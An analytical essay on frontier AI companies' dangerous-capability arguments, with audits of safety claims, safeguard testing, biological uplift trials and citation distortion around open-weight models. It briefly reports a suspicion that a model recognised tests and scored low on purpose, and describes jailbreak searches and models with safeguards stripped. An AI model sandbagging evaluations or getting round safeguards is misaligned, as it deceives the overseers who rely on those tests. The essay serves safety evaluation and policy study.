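The same difference in format changed the result for OpenAI. In the easier format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. In the harder format, which the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because it came out after the company's card. But the equal scores would have misled a reader who took them as a sign that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

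STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could satisfy every criterion and still draw a bad conclusion. The standard also didn't exist when the companies wrote these cards. Reed and colleagues chose cards that were among the most detailed available, so the typical card of the time was probably worse. The researchers also left out trials with human participants and open-ended attempts by experts to draw out harmful help, which developers may have relied on more than the benchmarks.

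### How many safety claims have support

Two audits cover a wider range of claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from Stanford's HELM project. Its three-point scale is aligned with the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes AI principles. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

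That leaves 45.6% of safety claims at the middle level, so a slightly lower threshold for "well supported" would change the headline figure considerably. The figure measures whether a reader can verify a claim, and a claim without published support may still be true.

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share, calculated by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. The ordinary formula for 412 independent claims gives almost the same interval. But these claims came from only 92 documents, and a careless author will tend to support all of their claims badly. If ratings within a document had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 40% wider. The figure for safety claims is less certain still, because they are only part of the 412.

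In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test to 61 claims by 12 model developers, checking whether an outsider could confirm each claim using only what the developer released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed. Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Neither audit looks separately at claims about dangerous abilities, but given the results of both, the gaps in the three cards were probably not unusual.

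### From missing abilities to working safeguards

By the time Reed and colleagues published their comparison, the companies had largely stopped making the argument it tested, at least for biology. In May 2025, Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that it could release the model because of safeguards. Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying the same about their most powerful models.

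OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. According to the reasoning preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' published documents, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took "a precautionary approach".

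Under the old argument, a company that was unsure about its test results could still conclude that the model was below the threshold. Under the precautionary argument, the company assumes that the model is above the threshold, so it no longer needs to prove that the model can't do something. It has to show instead that its safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without those safeguards.

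Stein-Perlman also reviewed these new claims. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a full argument. DeepMind had given almost no information about its safeguards, and he found xAI's claims dubious because its model answered some direct requests of the kind it supposedly refused. He was more worried about model theft. Anthropic said it was protected against organised criminals, but its security standard excluded many insiders, an exception the company had added shortly before it had to meet the standard. OpenAI didn't say which attackers it was protected against.

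Tests of safeguards have a weakness similar to that of tests for dangerous abilities. If testers fail to break the safeguards, either the safeguards are strong or the testers weren't good enough. More testing effort makes the first explanation more likely, and developers now report a lot of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. That figure measures how hard OpenAI looked, but readers also need to know what it found and how long each break took.

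OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires an attacker to succeed at several steps, with barriers at each one. This argument is weaker if attackers can retry or if the barriers don't fail independently. Suppose an attacker needs help with three steps, and the safeguards block each request 90% of the time. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three on the first try is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the attacker can try each step ten times, it rises to about 28%. If one jailbreak works on all three steps, the later barriers add no protection. The argument therefore depends on banning accounts after repeated attempts and searching for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI does both.

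An outside test in autumn 2026 showed the value of checking safeguards separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of that OpenAI model with different safeguards switched off. With all safeguards on, the model refused every request in one hazardous biology test. When the evaluators turned off the filters that surround the model, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% under the same conditions. Someone who got past the filters could therefore have had almost all of these requests accepted. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

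Tests of safeguards can produce results like this, but arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities rarely did. The test found a specific problem that OpenAI could fix, and the evaluators could check the fix. However, the repaired version passed the same test that had exposed the problem, which is weaker evidence than passing a new one.

Safeguards can also change after a developer has tested them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of requests blocked by the model's biology safeguards by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology. If this let nothing dangerous through, at least 85% of the earlier blocks must have been mistakes. According to Help Net Security, early testing of Fable 5.2 in November showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic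 described the safeguards as equally robust. Both changes may well be improvements for users. To support the robustness claim, Anthropic would need to run the same attacks against both versions and publish the results.

### How the argument looks in late 2026

The newer cards combine the two arguments. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. For this ability, Anthropic relies on safeguards in Fable and on vetting the organisations that use Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) states that strong safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone.

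Anthropic still uses the old argument for the next threshold, CB-2, which is the ability to replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not reach this threshold. It released Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, but the summary does not make clear whether these were the safeguards from the June launch or the looser ones from August.

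The two premises matter as much for CB-2 as they did for the 2025 thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, but asked what score would have put it above. In an exercise with teams of experts, graders gave no plan produced with a model more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That is some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, but it would be much stronger if the company had said beforehand what score would count as reaching the threshold, such as a 6.

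A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy, weeks before Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against CB-2. A company should be able to correct a badly worded threshold, and it could remove any suspicion about the change by also stating how each new model would fare under the old wording.

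Even a numerical threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, and in the November card the company said it believed internal use of Mythos 5.2 fell short of this. Mowshowitz objected that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the calculation reached 2 or more. On those numbers Anthropic was probably right, but a chance of about one in three of being wrong is high for a claim meant to rule something out. A day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

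OpenAI now relies more on safeguards. In July it argued that GPT-5.6 was below Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity because the models couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November card, in which OpenAI determined that both new models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI can no longer argue that the models fall below a higher level in cybersecurity, so the case for releasing them depends entirely on safeguards and on restricting who gets the more permissive versions.

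OpenAI still treats Critical as a level its models haven't reached in biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for High and Critical. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, because OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness than before. That is a guess, and different tests often give different results for other reasons. But if he is right, better prompts and more attempts might not show the model's full ability, because it would be scoring low on purpose.

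## Trials of biological uplift that disagree

Benchmarks of biological knowledge test a model by itself. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers run uplift trials, in which some participants have AI models and the internet, others have only the internet, and graders compare the results. In 2023, people debating the evidence on AI and bioterrorism had no published uplift trials to cite. There are now at least nine, and their headline results conflict.

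### Two trials of the same generation of models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using harmless materials and no written protocol. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The team preregistered the trial, publishing its main question and planned analysis before seeing the data.

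The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a very different result in 57 novices working entirely on computers. The participants answered questions or wrote code for eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

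That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is still a large gain, but it is less certain than the interval suggests. Ten people did all the written sets, switching between AI and internet-only conditions, so much of the result depends on how those ten use chatbots. Some participants also had experience of evaluating language models. On one long virology task, where the researchers gave everyone the key published paper, the AI group did no better (0.53 against 0.58).

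Zhang and colleagues also overstate their data on safeguards in their abstract. They write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. In fact, 10.4% of participants with AI mentioned difficulty and the other 89.6% gave no sign of it, which doesn't mean they reported having little.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Newer models therefore can't explain the difference.

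### The trials side by side

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Four of the five with ChatGPT finished the task within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. Later tests confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

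*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two 2024 studies of written work. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, graders found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not significant.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own early trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two more trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. The virology results below come from *RSP Evaluations*, part of an online summary of that card.

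| Trial | Participants | Setting | Number | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory | 153 | Completing three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (p = 0.759) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory | 10 | Finishing one task in two attempts | 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Computer | 57 | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
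| RAND | Mixed experience | Written plans | 36 | Graded viability of the plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | 100 | Graded accuracy and completeness | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | Written protocols | 33 | Graded score | 0.27 without AI, up to 0.68 with |

The participant details for the last three rows come partly from a review posted on an online forum in mid-2026. The review lists 33 participants for the Mythos Preview card without separating the card's two trials.

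### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues' p-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well relative to the other group about 76% of the time, by luck. It doesn't mean that there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference. A trial can also have a high p-value because it is too small to detect a real effect. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

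Suppose AI really doubles the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and each group has 76 people. The measured difference would vary from one run of the trial to the next, with a standard error of

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 76) ≈ 0.048

The true difference of 0.066 is about 1.37 standard errors, but a standard two-sided test calls a result significant only beyond 1.96. The power is the chance that luck supplies the missing 0.59:

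power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − 1.37) ≈ 0.28

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance of a value below a given point. The trial would therefore miss a true doubling about 72% of the time. The one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used has about the same power. With five finishers in the internet group, that test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least 13 of the 77 people with AI finished.

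Hong and colleagues give somewhat higher figures, 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling, and say that the trial was underpowered. They had planned for 90% power, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot work suggested. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power.

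Four finishers out of 77 are compatible with a true completion rate of about 2% to 13%, so the models of mid-2025 almost certainly did not raise novices' completion rate to anything like 40% under these conditions. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have either helped or hindered novices substantially.

The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. Three of the five people without AI finished it, so even if all five in the ChatGPT group had finished, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.22. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should drop significance tests and instead record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. That is sensible advice for a trial of ten people. The researchers noticed, for example, that an early version of the system repeatedly gave instructions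 to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards also has to know roughly how large the uplift is, which requires larger trials.

### What Hong and colleagues found across the tasks

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. If AI made no difference, the AI group would lead on at least four tasks about 19% of the time (6/32, treating the tasks as independent). The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The AI group succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

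Among the 128 participants who met the attendance standard, the gap in success rates was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate, because dropping the people who left can undo the balance that random assignment created, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a model to all five tasks together. The model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis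 after seeing the low completion rates, so the result is more a reason to run a larger trial than a finding in its own right.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked within tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a "positive trend". That seems fair, but the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because the same people attempted all the tasks and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

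Many biosecurity specialists expected tacit knowledge, the skill acquired by practice, to be the main barrier for novices. The trial only partly supports this. Cell culture, which is thought to depend on such skill, went better than expected even without AI. Participants struggled more with a task that required analysing sequences on a computer, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. A later analysis of the participants' chat transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

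Novices in the laboratory also got bad information, and many couldn't tell that it was bad, so the difference between the two trials of novices is not simply a gap between knowing what to do and doing it.

### Vote counting

Vote counting is a way to interpret conflicting trials by counting how many found a significant effect and siding with the majority. It ignores the sizes of the effects and the trials, so the Los Alamos pilot counts as much as a trial 15 times larger.

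Counting how many trials find a significant effect becomes more misleading as more small trials are added. Suppose ten teams each run a trial with 28% power, and AI doubles the success rate. On average, about three of them will find a significant effect, and the chance that six or more do is only about 3%. A reader who went with the majority would almost always conclude that AI had no effect, and with a hundred such trials would be practically certain to get it wrong.

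The forum review shows how conclusions can go wrong in a similar way. Its author searched widely but says the search was not systematic. The review sorts the trials by participants' experience and by setting, which keeps unlike trials apart and makes it easy to see that none tested people with biology training in a laboratory. It counts 11 trials, but its table has 11 entries from nine studies, because RAND's and OpenAI's each appear twice under different levels of experience. Only two entries, Zhang and colleagues' trial and Anthropic's from 2026, are marked as statistically significant.

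Two of its statements don't match the figures behind them:

- It says that no group was able to complete all the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, but nine people completed them, four with AI and five without.
- It says that OpenAI's experts gained twice as much as the students. On its own figures this is right for completeness (0.82 against 0.41 points out of 10), but for accuracy the experts gained three and a half times as much (0.88 against 0.25).

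The review also gives scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it for Anthropic's 2026 trials, whereas *RSP Evaluations* gives 0.68 and 0.27 for the virology trial. The figures may come from different trials or models, but the review doesn't identify the trial.

None of these slips changes the review's overall picture much, but its inference about danger is a more serious problem. The review concludes from the two laboratory trials that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous, then notes that both trials were too small to measure that uplift properly. If the trials could easily have missed a doubling, they can't support a conclusion about how large the uplift is, and neither trial addressed how much uplift would be dangerous.

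### Pooling the results

Pooling is the usual alternative to counting votes. A pooled estimate is one effect size computed from several results, with more weight on the precise ones. The common method for trials that differ is a random-effects model, which assumes that each trial has its own true effect and that these effects scatter around an average. If yᵢ is the effect that trial i measured and vᵢ is its squared standard error, then

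pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

The term τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials. Large trials dominate the average when τ² is zero, but all the trials count almost equally when it is large, because even a huge trial measures only one of many possible true effects.

To estimate τ², statisticians first measure how far the results lie from their average:

Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / vᵢ

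Here ȳ is the average with weights of 1/vᵢ. If k trials all had the same true effect, chance alone would make Q about k − 1. Anything much above that indicates heterogeneity, meaning differences between results that are larger than chance would produce. The share of the variation that chance doesn't explain is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

This method gives a very imprecise result for the two main trials. Analysts use the logarithm of the odds ratio, y, because it treats gains and losses symmetrically, and v is its variance. Hong and colleagues' completion figures give an odds ratio of 0.78, so y is −0.25 and v is 0.48. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16 gives a y of 1.43 and a v of 0.06. Q is then 5.2, compared with about 1 expected from chance alone, so I² is 81%. The estimated variance between trials, τ², is 1.14. The pooled odds ratio is 2.0, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 10.

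A headline claim that AI doubles a novice's odds of success would greatly understate the effect on written biology questions and has no real support for finishing a laboratory project. The interval is so wide that it includes almost any effect, and two trials are too few to estimate the variance between trials (τ²) reliably.

More trials would narrow the interval without making the average more meaningful. The outcomes in the table range from a graded paragraph to eight weeks of manual work, and the participants range from film graduates to PhD biologists. The models range from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, so an average would not describe any model now in use and would probably understate the uplift from the newest. According to the forum review, RAND's participants also used public models that refused some requests, while OpenAI's used research versions with fewer safeguards. A security analyst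 needs to know which people get help with which steps, and an average does not show this.

### Which trials could go together

The two laboratory trials of novices are the most obvious pair to pool. Together they give an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval of 0.29 to 3.3. Hong and colleagues' trial has 81% of the weight, so the pilot adds very little. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the pilot's staff helped participants.

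RAND's and OpenAI's studies are also fairly similar, because both had people use early models to write about biological attacks and compared them with people who had only the internet. Their grading scales differ, so an analyst would first have to divide the score difference between groups in each trial by that trial's spread of scores, and this would not correct for the difference in the models' safeguards.

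Anthropic's successive trials could be the best candidates for averaging if the company kept the same tasks and marking scheme. But each trial tests a newer model, so plotting uplift against the model's release date would be more informative. Such a series would also address a complaint in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post in which the author argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices and will come first. That is plausible because experts can spot wrong answers, but nobody has yet tested it in a laboratory.

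### How later writers cite the trials

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that the uplift estimates "should not be compared directly", but earlier in the same section they compare Zhang and colleagues' result with Hong and colleagues' and suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The suggestion is probably right, but the two trials also differ in their participants, outcomes and difficulty. Chan and colleagues also repeat the phrase "4.16 times more accurate" without saying that the figure refers to odds. In their abstract, they attribute the weak laboratory results to tacit knowledge and physical execution, and don't mention the models' wrong answers. To their credit, they cite a later analysis arguing that trials like this understate the risk.

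Shorter accounts lose other details. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February papers, describes both as randomised controlled trials, but the ten people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks alternated between conditions in a fixed order. Hindustan Times calls Hong and colleagues' trial the first randomised trial of uplift in a laboratory, although the Los Alamos team had already assigned its ten participants at random.

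Anthropic's own trials have influenced release decisions more directly, as with the safeguards on Opus 4. Hong and colleagues' result is not evidence against the company's later judgement that Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold, because their participants used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1.

### What the result did to forecasts

Before anyone knew the outcome of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. They included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the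 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. By the post's count, 26 of the 65 who answered the second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This doesn't support the statement in the post's summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates.

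A small change seems about right. The trial is strong evidence against the 27% that the forecasters had expected but weak evidence about a doubling, and it covers only one route to an outbreak. Forecasts also moved closer together in the second survey, but the trial may not be the only reason, because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found 25% completing with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Asking in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

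### Trials and release schedules

One of the people who ran the laboratory trial drew five lessons from it in a post for the evaluator METR. The main one is that such trials take too long to run before every release. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers can run on every model.

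Money is not the main obstacle, according to the post. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark. Finding people who could run it was harder, since it took a team of four more than a year. The author was recommending Active Site as a place for such work, so had some interest in this conclusion, but the cost figures make it plausible.

The post also warns that trials can underestimate what a model makes possible. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to help with failed experiments. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be even harder to design, and the post recommends starting pilots now. It also advises developers to build safeguards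 before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

A repeat of the same size could detect large effects. If AI raised completion by 15 percentage points, the post's example, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect it roughly three-quarters of the time. It would usually miss a doubling from a base rate as low as 6.6%, so to detect one the organisers would need more people or tasks that more novices can finish.

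Running trials after release works only if the developer can act on the results. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds more uplift than expected. The post accepts a few months of higher risk in that case if misuse is unlikely. It does not accept that risk for releases that can't be undone, such as models whose weights anyone can download.

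## A policy paper's citations on open models and bioterrorism

Later writers lost or changed some details when they retold the results of the uplift trials. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) measured how this kind of retelling can affect what a whole field believes. Greenberg studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established. Greenberg searched a medical database for every English-language paper that discussed the claim, found 242, and mapped the 675 citations used to support their statements about it.

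### How a claim about muscle disease came to look settled

Greenberg found three distortions, which he calls citation bias, amplification and invention. Citation bias means ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. It is a form of selective citation, which means citing only the studies that support a claim.

Four experimental papers supported the claim. All came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers reported results that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supportive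 papers, which never cited one of the two again.

Selective citation can be unintentional. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing three twin studies with similar results in talks for a year or two while forgetting a fourth with conflicting results, despite having collaborated with the people who wrote it.

Amplification means spreading a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 new paths to those experiments, although nobody has done a new experiment. In the network Greenberg studied, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553.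 Only 28 paths led to criticism of the claim. Of all the paths, 95% went through four reviews by one research group.

Invention means creating a fact through citation alone. For example, 27 papers stated, some as a hypothesis and some as a fact, that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Of the 37 citations they used to support this, nine led to papers that did not discuss timing. In another case, researchers found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

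To test whether selective citation had made the claim look settled, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the critical results. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities on the question. Greenberg did not test whether the claim itself is true, and his method requires someone to judge what each citation means, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network around an operation for cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters cited one another heavily, and an article questioning the operation received only two citations.

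### Ten references about biological weapons

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers should not publish the weights of some future AI models, at least at first. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't take them back. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and discussed biological weapons as one of several dangers.

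Later that year, a critic followed every citation on biological risk that they could find in the paper and posted the results. The critic argued that this risk justifies restricting open models only if the models give people information they couldn't easily get elsewhere and a lack of that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon.

The main passages on biological and chemical weapons cite ten sources. The table combines the critic's findings with the wording of the paper itself.

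| Source | What Seger and colleagues cite it for | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Student experiment at MIT | Models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research | An experiment with no internet-only group |
| Essay on AI and biological misuse | Models could make known weapons easier for non-experts to obtain | Arguments, plus the student experiment |
| Chair's statement from a biosecurity meeting | AI might soon pose extreme biological risks | Mostly government documents, plus the student experiment |
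| Anthropic blog post | Models could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone | Anthropic's unpublished tests |
| Newspaper article on testimony by Anthropic's chief executive | Claude 2 has significant potential for biosecurity risks | A repeat of Anthropic's conclusions |
| GPT-4 system card | GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds | OpenAI's tests, with no comparison with web search |
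| Two papers on AI agents for chemistry | Models can help to automate research | Demonstrations with tools supplied by experts |
| Study of drug-discovery software | Specialised AI tools can help design toxins | Software that is not a language model |
| Proposed US law | Lawmakers take the threat seriously | No evidence about models |

Three of the ten references lead to the same experiment, and two lead to Anthropic's tests. The critic wrote that everything except Anthropic's statements rested on that one experiment. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI's tests were separate and the essay made its own arguments. But none of the ten sources gives published data on whether a language model helps a would-be attacker more than the internet does.

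These chains end at an experiment by Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*. They gave non-scientist students an hour to find out whether chatbots could help someone without expertise to cause a pandemic. The chatbots provided a good deal of relevant information, and Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. According to a later review, the experiment involved three groups of three or four students. It does show that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with non-scientists. But no group used only a search engine, so the result is little evidence of how much the chatbots added, if anything.

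Anthropic's tests are the only ones in the table that address the right comparison. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with its models, and the company concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" and expected it to grow within two to three years. But it didn't publish its data or method, so readers couldn't tell how small the effect was or whether the experts had spent similar time searching the web.

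Greenberg's categories fit parts of this case. The essay and the chair's statement amplified the student experiment by adding references without adding data. The essay also described the risks as largely speculative and called for careful experiments, but the way the policy paper cites it would not lead a reader to expect this caution. The description of the GPT-4 tests also differs from OpenAI's, which referred to compounds with information publicly available online and so makes the result much less alarming.

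Citation bias is harder to establish, because no uplift trials existed yet for the policy paper to omit. The critic pointed to one paper it had neglected, which argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than learning how. But the critic traced only one paper's references, whereas Greenberg collected a whole literature, so this check can't show how common the problem was.

The bad citations mean that the paper's readers had less evidence of danger from open models than the number of references suggested, but they don't show that the models were safe.

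### What the experimenters conceded

A second experiment appeared while the critic was writing, and the post covered it as well. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people with varying knowledge of biology. The participants played an openly malicious character trying to obtain a historical virus. They questioned two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, the standard one and one whose safeguards other developers had removed. The standard version usually refused, while the other usually tried to answer. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came close.

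Participants could search the web as well as use the models, but again no group had only the web. The conclusion was that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards. That holds only if safeguards are easy to remove and future models are capable enough for removal to matter. The experiment supports the first condition well, since the version without safeguards cost about $200 to make. It provides almost no evidence about the second, which rests on a forecast.

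One of the experimenters replied under the post. They agreed that a group using only a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. They also agreed that the study didn't show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. They conceded that the team could perhaps have made its argument without the experiment, but thought policymakers would have found the argument less clear.

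The experimenter still defended the argument about future models. They wrote that textbooks already contained information about pathogens, but a model could act as a cheap expert tutor that explains the material and helps when something goes wrong. They asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who wouldn't had to explain why weapons research was different.

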